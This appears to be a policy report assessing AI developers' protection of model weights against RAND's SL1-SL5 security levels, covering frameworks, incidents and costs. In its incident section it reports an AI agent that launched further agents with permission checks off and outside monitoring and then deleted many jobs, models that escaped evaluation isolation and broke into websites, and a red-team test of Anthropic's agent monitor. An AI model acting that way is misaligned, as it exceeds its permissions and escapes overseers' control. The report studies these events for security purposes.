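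xAI has a single security standard. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. This excludes states and plainly includes criminal gangs. A disgruntled employee is also a motivated non-state actor, but xAI did not say whether it meant to include its own staff, so the standard has the same ambiguity that Anthropic resolved in its footnote.

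Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) defines its tiers by the harm a model could enable. A "high" risk model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a biological weapon. Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. A "critical" risk model would uniquely enable such an outcome. Meta would stop developing it, restrict access to a small number of experts, and prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition makes this tier impossible to place on the RAND scale, because the measures that would stop a state are the most likely to be commercially impracticable.

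Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) sets one threshold in each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, the framework calls for security measures that prevent unauthorised access to the weights. Amazon describes the tools it would use, including its own server hardware and key management service, but not the attackers they should stop.

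In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by the risk they pose. The zones don't correspond to types of attacker, as the RAND levels do, so they have no RAND equivalent. For developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot AI, a security tier could matter only before release.

### The tiers side by side

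In the last column, "Stated" means the developer itself names the RAND level, and "Inferred" means the match comes from comparing the developer's wording with RAND's definitions and measures.

| Developer and tier | Main trigger | What the tier specifies | Nearest RAND level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-2 | Models below the ASL-3 thresholds | Most opportunistic attackers | SL2 | Inferred |
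| Anthropic ASL-3, to 13 May 2025 | Weapons help for people with basic training; automation of entry-level AI research | Non-state attackers and most insiders | SL3 | Inferred |
| Anthropic ASL-3, from 14 May 2025 | Same | Non-state attackers, but only insiders without access to systems that process weights | Between SL2 and SL3 | Inferred |
| Anthropic ASL-4, planned before 2026 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | State attackers | SL4 or higher | Inferred |
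| OpenAI High | Weapons help for novices; automated cyberattacks; a capable research assistant | A list of controls | SL2, with parts of SL3 | Inferred |
| OpenAI Critical | New weapons; zero-days in many well-defended systems; full automation of AI research | A halt until OpenAI specifies controls | Unclear | None possible |
| Google DeepMind, misuse levels | Significant help with weapons or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | A RAND level | SL2 | Stated |
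| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI progress well above its historical rate | A RAND level | SL3 | Stated |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | Full automation of AI research teams | A RAND level | SL4 | Stated |
| Microsoft high | High risk in a tracked area | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 | Inferred |
| Microsoft critical | Critical risk in a tracked area | Examples of likely controls | Parts of SL4 | Inferred |
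| xAI | A single standard | Motivated non-state actors | SL3 if it covers insiders | Inferred |
| Meta high and critical | Significant help towards a catastrophe, or uniquely enabling one | Restricted access and protection against theft | Unclear | None possible |
| Amazon | A critical threshold in any of three areas | A list of controls | SL2 or SL3 | Inferred |

The inferred matches are rough because developers specify different things. When developers name the attackers a tier should stop, as Microsoft and xAI do, the tier can be compared fairly directly with RAND's definitions. The comparison still depends on how each attacker is defined and how often the defence should succeed. RAND says only that an SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, while xAI promises to "prevent" theft, which, taken literally, is a stronger claim than RAND makes even for SL5.

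Some tiers, such as those at OpenAI and Amazon, name specific controls, which have to be compared with RAND's benchmarks. A developer must have every measure in a level's benchmark to reach that level, so it might have nine-tenths of the SL3 measures and still be at SL2. Broad terms such as "access management" fit several levels, which makes it hard to tell which one a developer has reached. For instance, SL1 and SL3 both restrict people to the permissions they need, but only SL3 requires that researchers be kept from copying the weights.

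Meta's tiers describe the harm a model could do, which indicates how much is at stake in a theft but not how strong the security must be. A company could agree with Meta about which models are dangerous and still choose a much higher or lower security level for them.

Because of these differences, similar triggers also lead to different protection. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, Google's minimum is SL2, OpenAI requires its High controls, and Anthropic aimed to prevent theft by organised criminals but, after May 2025, not by its own researchers. The frameworks were closer on a model that could fully automate AI research. Google recommends SL4, Anthropic's old policy called for security against states, and OpenAI's 2025 framework requires development to halt until the company has specified suitable controls. Since Anthropic rewrote its policy, none of the three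 has an unconditional public commitment to reach a named level of security against states before developing such a model.

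## Where leading developers stand today

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, well short of the level needed to stop a state. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

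*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes two former officials on the companies' security. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

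Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This reply confirms that the assessments exist and that RAND made them, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credited RAND only with writing the standards. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered its questions.

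### How far to trust a rating from outside

Lack of access weakens a finding that a developer meets SL3 more than a finding that it falls short. Confirming SL3 requires checking every measure, but a single missing measure puts a developer below it, and an outsider can sometimes learn of a gap from a published policy or a former employee. In the estimate "at or just below SL3", "below" is therefore more believable than "at", although an outsider could also mistake a secret control for a missing one.

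A developer "just below" SL3 is at SL2, and could lack one research tool or a whole insider threat programme. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes names the missing measures, so the ratings give little idea of how much work remains.

On RAND's scale, a company at SL3 isn't reliably protected even against a state's ordinary operations. Some of the coverage made the exposure sound narrower. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reported that the companies can handle routine cyberattacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by well-resourced states. Faisal describes SL3 as enough to keep out criminals and other groups without state backing, but omits insiders, who are the other half of the SL3 definition.

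Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave a slightly higher rating, describing the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The two ratings agree closely, but they may not be independent, because outsiders who rate the same companies tend to read the same published policies and risk reports.

The story appeared two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet noted that US authorities did not see an immediate or widespread danger. A mathematical discovery is as hard to contain as the algorithmic insights that RAND studied. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still lose a discovery through a similar breach.

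### What Anthropic says about itself

Anthropic's own reports, which don't rely on an anonymous source, support about the same rating. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its security programme protected ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers. It excluded states with novel chains of zero-days from the programme's scope, along with the "sophisticated" insiders it had excluded since May 2025. Anthropic said that defending against these two groups would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

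SL3 requires protection against insiders. Anthropic has said it does not yet have this protection against the insiders with the most access, which describes a system below SL3. Rosen's remark therefore added little to what Anthropic had already published. Companies rarely overstate their own weaknesses, so this admission is some of the best evidence available. Anthropic's claim in the same statement that it can stop criminals and corporate spies deserves more caution because it is a claim of strength.

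The February report lists ten notable controls. The last column below is an inference from how each control works.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect on an employee who already has access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows large transfers and makes them easier to notice | Strong |
| Second person's approval | Requires a colleague to approve access to the weights | Strong, unless the colleague is complicit or deceived |
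| Cloud storage restrictions | Stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | Strong |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Some, though the employee's normal work provides cover |
| Approved software only | Blocks unapproved programs on staff devices | Some |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one area from moving to another | Little, if the job is in the sensitive area |
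| Physical security keys | Defeat fake login pages | None |
| Approved devices only | Keeps other machines from logging in | None |
| Hourly re-authentication | Limits the use of a stolen login for a privileged cloud account | None |
| Network location rules | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks | Little |

Only three of the ten controls would clearly hold back such an employee. Most of the others protect against someone using a stolen employee login. The list covers only "notable" controls, so Anthropic may well have other measures against insiders. But Anthropic's six categories of attack also lean towards technical routes: compromised staff devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, gaining extra permissions, and removing data. None is devoted to bribery, extortion or planted employees, which RAND puts in a separate category.

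A few of Anthropic's models run under much stricter rules. Claude Gov, a version with extra training for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and works inside an accredited network. In February, the most capable model underlying Claude Gov was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to ordinary customers. A thief who wanted that model's abilities would target the commercial copy, so protecting the classified one adds little to the company's overall security rating.

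### What changed between February and August

The August report kept the same two groups out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, had security good enough to stop them. Anthropic knows this about its own systems but can only make an informed guess about its rivals, and it has an interest in presenting the gap as an industry-wide problem.

Anthropic also expects the gap to become harder to close, for three reasons:

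- It keeps adding computing power from several providers whose security is not equally mature, and each addition gives attackers more places to try.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers with AI help may outpace what a developer can reliably stop.
- The easier ways to copy or misuse a model are closing, which makes theft of the weights more attractive by comparison.

The last of these is a side effect of other safety work. Distillation is a cheaper way than theft to obtain some of a model's abilities. Anthropic now tries to make it less effective by showing customers summaries of the model's reasoning and having a smaller model paraphrase the explanatory text that the main model writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyber skills, but the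 results for biology were mixed. By mid-July the defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust". If they improve, a rival state will have more reason to steal the weights.

The published list of controls became harder to assess. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one of the ten, the rule about a second person's approval. In August it redacted caveats on six and did not identify which six. The controls may have weakened, or Anthropic may have written more frankly for the people who see the full text. The full text of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, also from February, went to an internal stress-testing team and other technical staff, with some outside reviewers to follow. Anthropic asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a modest check on excessive secrecy.

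### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Critics on an AI safety forum have disputed whether Anthropic met even its own 2025 standard. They believed version 2.2 of its policy required Anthropic to protect its weights from its cloud providers' staff, and they questioned whether it could.

The critics' argument depends on who counts as an "insider". The policy excused Anthropic from stopping its most dangerous insiders, but the critics read it as defining insiders as Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, a technician or executive at a cloud provider is an outsider, and the policy did require Anthropic to stop outsiders engaged in corporate espionage. That requirement is hard to meet because, without chips that resist physical attacks, Anthropic has to rely heavily on the providers' own guards, locks and staff rules.

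Someone at Anthropic wrote a reply accepting part of the critics' reading. The writer thought the standard did cover partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The writer had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees and broadly complied with the letter and spirit of its standard, but said that this was not their decision and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The writer also said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

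The reply addresses a technician who might tamper with a server, but it is less clear about an administrator or executive who could arrange authorised access. It is also one employee's impression, offered without test results. The critics showed that the policy seemed to cover people Anthropic had not publicly shown it could stop. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't establish that such a person could take the weights.

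Later changes make the dispute hard to settle. In its February report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without mentioning who employs them. If a cloud technician counts as an insider, the new wording may exclude the people the dispute was about. Anthropic also dropped its lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid", so outsiders can no longer check compliance item by item.

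### Audits, tests and incidents

Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is a looser claim than certification. SOC 2 Type 2 is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for managing information security and AI, respectively. None of the three frameworks grades a system by the attackers it could stop, so a company could pass all of them and still be at SL2 or SL3.

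If outsiders with full access tried to steal the weights and the results were published, that would be much stronger evidence than an audit. Part of Anthropic's monitoring has been tested in roughly this way. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, according to ai.rud.is. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise did not cover the protection of weights, but it suggests that internal documents alone would give too favourable a picture.

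Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic has disclosed several security incidents. In the April 2026 case, contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached any weights.

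The two weeks matter more than the 90 minutes, because a theft of weights that went unnoticed for that long could succeed even if outgoing data were limited to one megabyte per second. At that rate, a four-bit copy of the two-terabyte model in the SL4 example would take six days to send. This comparison is rough, since a theft of weights might trigger quite different alarms from misuse of a key.

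In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered none of them. Staff noticed only after one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters. Nothing suggests that the agents accessed the weights.

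A third lapse concerned isolation. thezvi notes that models in one evaluation had open internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic had not intended, and that there were three break-ins at real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. The environment was for testing models, not storing weights, so it may have been less strictly isolated. Still, RAND's SL4 includes an automatic test for this fault, using a program that keeps trying to contact the internet from inside an isolated system.

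These incidents make Anthropic look bad partly because it published them. A company that disclosed less would look safer, so the incidents are a poor basis for ranking Anthropic against OpenAI or any other developer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The evidence on other developers is thinner and mostly older. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had looked into security at AI labs, told The Washington Times (June 2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind replied only in general terms that it takes security seriously.

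Harris's ranking is plausible for Google, which runs its own data centres and has long experience with state attackers. But such a large company also has more staff, suppliers and systems to watch. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels, though a recommendation of SL3 or SL4 is not evidence that Google has reached that level.

The LLaMA weights leaked after Meta chose to share them with researchers, so the leak reveals little about how well Meta would guard a model it meant to keep closed. xAI's claim that it can stop motivated non-state actors is the weakest kind of self-report, because it is favourable to xAI and no published test supports it.

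For Chinese developers that keep a model closed, RAND's scale would work in the same way, with American agencies among the likely attackers.

### Recent steps

Both OpenAI and Anthropic present their security as unfinished. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, beginning with security. Its model weights have also become more valuable to steal. The August risk report covered an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so a thief inside the company could now take a better model than any customer can use.

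OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its staff vetting by July 2025, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Financial Times and cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The work reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, amid allegations that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's output for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Vetting and need-to-know rules address insider threats, the part of SL3 where Anthropic's own account is weakest. They would do much less against distillation, which requires only customer access.

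By November 2026 the labs were also recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Such recruits could give a security team the first-hand experience of state attackers that RAND wants at SL4.

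Former intelligence officers know how states operate, but they can't share classified information with colleagues who lack clearances. Rosen therefore wants the government to give AI companies access to classified threat assessments and specialised cybersecurity expertise. She also called for isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. A company could begin all three without waiting for the government.

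## Whether a security level measures real security

A rating such as "at or just below SL3" is useful only if companies with higher ratings are harder to steal from. Nobody has demonstrated this, though it is plausible because each of RAND's levels adds defences to the one below. Some objections to graded scales would remain even if somebody did demonstrate it.

### One number for many kinds of defence

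Imagine two companies. The first has software security good enough for SL4 but doesn't screen its staff. The second has excellent guards and vetting but takes three weeks to install critical updates on its production systems, the longest that SL2 allows. Both are at SL2, but a thief would probably bribe someone at the first and exploit a published flaw at the second.

Rating a developer by its weakest area helps show whether a given attacker could get in, but is less helpful for deciding what to fix next. A developer could report a separate level for each of RAND's nine categories of attack, with the lowest as its overall rating. Publishing this profile would show thieves which defenses are weakest, so it would work better as a confidential report to a regulator or an auditor.

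The rating also covers only the weights, and a developer can guard those well while losing the methods behind its next model. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate five-level scale for protecting these methods, or algorithmic insights. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as getting a researcher to reveal them in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, this is an informal need-to-know habit. By level 5, nobody is allowed to work across the most sensitive compartments, and researchers might face travel restrictions and live on site.

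A developer's weights and insights can have different security ratings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it expects spies to target the weights. That could be a serious mistake, because a stolen method can improve every later generation of a rival's models if the rival has the chips and engineers to use it.

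### Expert opinion and the cost of a real test

Counting thefts at companies on each level would not validate the scale, because there are too few frontier developers and the count would miss thefts that stayed secret. That is a good reason to ask experts instead, but the experts could still be wrong.

Experts' answers also depend on their professional backgrounds. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists about insights, some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might have defined the upper levels differently. The team also calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable experts think an attacker is with how strong they think the defences are. These scores can reveal a level that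 is inconsistent with the panel's own views, but the estimates of attackers and defences are both still expert opinion.

A developer could get better evidence by hiring teams to attempt the theft with the resources of each attacker class. A system that stopped only half of such operations would survive five in a row about 3% of the time, so five failed attempts would be fairly good evidence that a system stops most of them. It would take 29 failed attempts in a row to show with similar confidence that it stops at least 90%. The table uses RAND's maximum budget for each class.

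| Level tested | Budget per attempt | Five attempts | 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $29,000 |
| SL2 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $290,000 |
| SL3 | $1 million | $5 million | $29 million |
| SL4 | $10 million | $50 million | $290 million |
| SL5 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $29 billion |

Testing SL2 thoroughly would cost less than 0.4% of GPT-4's reported training cost, while testing SL5 would cost about 370 times GPT-4's training cost. These figures understate the cost of testing the upper levels, because RAND's budgets exclude the tools and access that a state has built up over decades. Hired testers also can't blackmail an employee's family. Developers could therefore have evidence that they meet the lower levels within a year or two if they wanted it, but deciding whether a developer meets SL5 will probably always be a matter of judgement.

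### When the checklist becomes the goal

RAND warns that a company can follow all the instructions in a flexible framework and still be insecure, while a prescriptive framework may lead it to concentrate on the listed requirements and neglect its particular weaknesses.

A grade can measure something narrower than security, as one of RAND's requirements shows. At SL4, RAND requires all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, a graded scheme for software supply chains. RAND points out that SLSA mainly covers how a program was built. It doesn't cover the outside components the program relies on or rule out malicious changes to the source code, so a program can meet level 3 and still contain a backdoor.

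Some sceptics from the security profession say that formal levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, when the policy itself may be wrong. They also say that organisations often ask for a very high level of assurance, refuse the one measure that would provide it, and then adopt a weaker substitute that they call equivalent. The wording of RAND's benchmarks makes this possible. For example, the SL3 benchmarks include "NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent", and the SL5 benchmarks include protection "equivalent" to Top Secret rules.

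RAND says its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A company that misses one measure may have achieved the same result another way, but one that consistently falls short probably can't stop the attackers that the level is meant to stop. On this view, failing a benchmark is more informative than passing it. RAND also includes tests by outside attackers from SL2 upwards, so a company can't reach those levels on paperwork alone. Dropping the benchmarks would bring back the problem of 2023, when companies promised "appropriately secure" environments and nobody could say what that excluded.

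### What four layers are worth

SL4 requires four independent security layers. If each layer stops 90% of attempts and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The chance is one in 100 for SL3's two layers and one in 100 million for SL5's eight.

A shared weakness, like the corrupt administrator in the SL5 example, invalidates these figures. If an attacker wins over that person in one in 100 operations, about one in 99 operations succeeds against four layers, roughly 100 times the calculated rate. A supplier whose software runs in every layer creates the same problem.

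Layers can also fail together even when they share nothing, because the same attacker faces each of them. Suppose 90% of operations are routine and have a 1% chance of beating any given layer, while the other 10% are exceptionally skilled and have a 91% chance. Each layer still stops 90% of attempts on average, but about 7% of all operations get through four layers, because an attacker who can beat one layer can usually beat the rest.

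Four defences under one administrator do not count as four independent layers under RAND's definition of independence. Independence is hard to check because testing each layer separately can show how often it fails, but not how often it fails at the same time as the others. A developer would also need to list every person, supplier and piece of software that the layers share.

The top level of the insight scale adds separate procurement channels for different compartments. That would be hard to do for weights because so few companies make advanced accelerators. "One in 10,000" is best treated as the most that four layers could achieve at those failure rates, and a real system will probably do much worse.

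### Attackers with AI

RAND defines its attackers by people, time and money, and AI has changed what a given budget can buy. In 2024, RAND expected capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws, or zero-days, at a time. For scale, it noted that researchers had reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model has since found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in the security-focused system OpenBSD. The UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

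At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

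The official's version is safer to rely on, but it is still a problem for SL5, which borrows many of its rules from classified systems. If a model can find flaws in those systems within hours, following the same rules won't keep a developer's software free of flaws. But finding a flaw is only one step towards stealing a file. SecurityWeek also reported that Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects, though some of these vulnerabilities may turn out to be harmless or unusable.

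Some evidence suggests that AI is carrying out whole intrusions. According to Shalev (2026), in *America Is Under Cyberattack by New Autonomous Agent Hackers*, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that hackers were using ARTEX, a program that attacks networks by itself. Some intrusions reportedly took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The article is a newsletter post with an alarmist headline, so its details deserve caution.

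If the figure is right, some of RAND's deadlines look slow, such as the seven days that SL3 allows for critical updates to production systems. A published fix helps attackers work out the flaw, and SecurityWeek reported that publicly available models with their safeguards off can build working exploits before the fix is installed. Limits on outgoing data hold up better, because breaking in faster doesn't let attackers send out a large file any faster.

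### Whether to re-score the levels every year

These changes make each level's definition and benchmark diverge. By definition, an SL3 system can likely stop a crime syndicate, so the standard rises as syndicates improve. But the SL3 benchmark is a fixed list from 2024. A company that changed nothing could therefore still meet the benchmark in 2026 while no longer meeting the definition, and "SL3" alone doesn't show which of the two a rating refers to.

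RAND expected the benchmarks to need corrections over time, but the insight scale of July 2026 still builds on the 2024 measures for weights. Re-scoring the attack vectors every year would keep the lists closer to the definitions, but developers need years to build the facilities for SL5 and can't redesign them annually. A new panel might also give different scores simply because it had different members.

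A reasonable compromise would be to keep the definitions, date every rating, and review only the fast-changing attack vectors each year. RAND's list of these would need to grow, because finding ordinary software flaws in bulk now seems to be changing at least as fast as the AI-specific attacks already on it. The same experts could also score a few unchanged vectors each time, which would help separate real changes from shifts in the experts' mood.

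The lower levels probably need this most. SL1 to SL3 depend heavily on software defences, and 15 of the 38 vectors fall in the four categories of conventional digital attack, where AI has made the clearest difference. Physical defences are less exposed to AI-assisted attack, since a cable that physically can't carry more data has no code to exploit, and AI does little to help an attacker get past an armed guard.

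### How much AI helps the defender

Defenders can use the same models. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to be able to find important zero-days, and at SL5 to search for them proactively. Few people have that skill, so a model that has it could help more companies meet these requirements. Developers can also run the model on their own source code before attackers see the finished product.

More than 100 security specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, made a similar case to the US government in June 2026. The government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. The specialists wrote that removing good defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. They added that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many of the specialists already used other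 models for security audits. That weakens the case for the ban, but it also means attackers have plenty of alternatives.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to repair and test every affected system. Repairs can be disruptive even for specialists. In November 2026, the NSA's classified internal network was unreliable for at least two days. A source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) blamed maintenance affecting the programming language PHP, apparently connected with a vulnerability. Whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability remained unknown.

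Using AI internally also creates new routes for leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to staff who aren't cleared for it. Level 4 of their scale bans assistants that don't run locally. For now, AI probably favours developers if they can fix flaws within hours, and attackers if fixes take weeks. The speed of repair may therefore be a better measure of a company's security than the number of flaws it finds.

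### Can anyone keep a file from a determined state?

Some sceptics reject the top of the scale altogether because they think nobody can keep a file in daily use from a state that badly wants it, whatever the benchmark. They also complain that RAND left out standard espionage techniques. The insight scale partly supports this complaint, since it lists seduction and front operations, neither of which had its own entry in 2024.

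DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026. A source said classified systems were unaffected. This adds some support to the case for isolating the most valuable systems, though a single incident can't show that isolation works, and a quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed.

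The objection defeats any promise of "state-proof" security, but it is weaker against SL5, which RAND defines much more cautiously. RAND does not give the 80% to 90% chance of holding out for two years that some supporters read into the definition, and nobody has the data to support such a figure.

Security that eventually fails can still be worth having. If breaching any frontier developer took one of the few top-priority operations a state can run, the state would have to choose among developers and give up other targets.

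Delaying a theft also reduces what the thief gains. If the computing power needed to match a given model continues to halve every eight months, a state could train an equivalent after 16 months with a quarter of the computing power, so stealing the model then would save it much less than stealing it immediately. This argument works best for commercial and strategic advantage. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, a 16-month delay is valuable mainly if governments and developers use it to prepare.

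## What closing the gap costs in money, time and research speed

Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's levels, expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP)'s 2025 proposal for a national sprint to SL5, covers only the facilities, and Nevo gives no total for the rest of the programme. Slower research could cost a developer more than most of the security measures, and that cost is much harder to estimate.

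### The proposed sprint

Nevo proposes a two- to three-year programme in which the White House's National Security Council and science and technology office would coordinate the agencies. Each project would also be useful on its own.

| Work package | Main tasks | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that AI companies depend on, replace insecure parts, and make formal verification usable by non-specialists | The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for audits; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for the rest |
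| Hardware | Develop chips that resist tampering and leak fewer signals; map the suppliers | The National Science Foundation and DARPA for research; the Commerce Department for the map |
| Personnel | Design screening that doesn't hold up hiring too much; set guidelines for access to weights | CISA, with other agencies |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then build full-scale data centres | The Defense or Energy Department, with AI developers, chip makers and cloud providers |
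| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter to test them; report on foreign threats | The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, with other intelligence agencies |

The government would own the full-scale data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Nevo doesn't say how the two sides would split the cost. The pilots would run models but not train large ones from scratch. They would handle sensitive government work and provide emergency hosting for any model found after training to need SL5.

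Nevo wants the United States to have the option of SL5 and argues that having it does not in itself slow AI progress. That is convincing for research and small pilots, but a full-scale data centre costs money whether or not anyone applies its strictest rules. At 5% interest, tying up $20 billion in one costs $1 billion a year, so the owners would probably want to use it for ordinary work until the strictest rules are needed.

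The timetable looks tight for hardware. Nevo's minimum target for the research is Technology Readiness Level 5 on a nine-level scale, which means engineers have tested the technology in realistic conditions. A manufacturer would still have to turn it into a product, so developers could have no suitable chip to buy even if the sprint meets this target on time.

### Buildings, chips, code and staff

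Nevo's figure combines the cost of security with that of an ordinary AI data centre, and a developer that planned to build one anyway would pay only the difference. Thiergart and colleagues give no prices in the draft SL5 standard. They also haven't settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding each rack needs, or how far to separate the power and cooling of different Red Zones, and these choices could change the price considerably. The price of an ordinary SCIF would be a poor guide, because SCIF rules weren't designed for halls full of accelerators.

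ynet reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic invest billions of dollars in developing their models. For a sense of scale, imagine a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing. The lowest sum that fits Nevo's description, $20 billion, would pay for two years of its computing. It is also 20 times the maximum budget that RAND gives a state's top-priority operation, though one data centre would have to withstand many such operations.

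Confidential computing adds to the computing bill if encryption and checks slow the chips down. If its chips ran 5% slower, the imaginary developer would need about 5.3% more of them to do the same work, which would cost around $530 million a year. At 20% slower, it would need 25% more, costing $2.5 billion a year. The 5% and 20% slowdowns are only examples, and the real figure depends on the chip and the task.

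Reviewing software could take a lot of labour. According to Nevo, leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code. A reviewer who checked 1,000 lines a day would need about 4,000 working years to get through one billion. Automated tools can speed this up, but the surest way to reduce the work is to allow less code near the weights. For this reason, Thiergart wants radically simpler training software, and in 2025 listed how to build it as an open problem.

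The security team of about 100 people that RAND describes for SL4 would cost $50 million a year at an assumed $500,000 per person, or only 0.5% of the imaginary developer's computing budget. Vetting delays could cost more. If the company hires 500 people a year and each waits three months for approval, it loses 125 working years, worth about $63 million at the same rate. The draft standard would recover some of this time by allowing provisional access, with extra safeguards, during vetting.

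Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry. Developers also employ many technical staff who are not US citizens, and Thiergart thinks the companies could not replace some of those in critical jobs. If SL5 forced these people out, losing their skills could matter far more than the cost of the background checks.

### Preparations that take years

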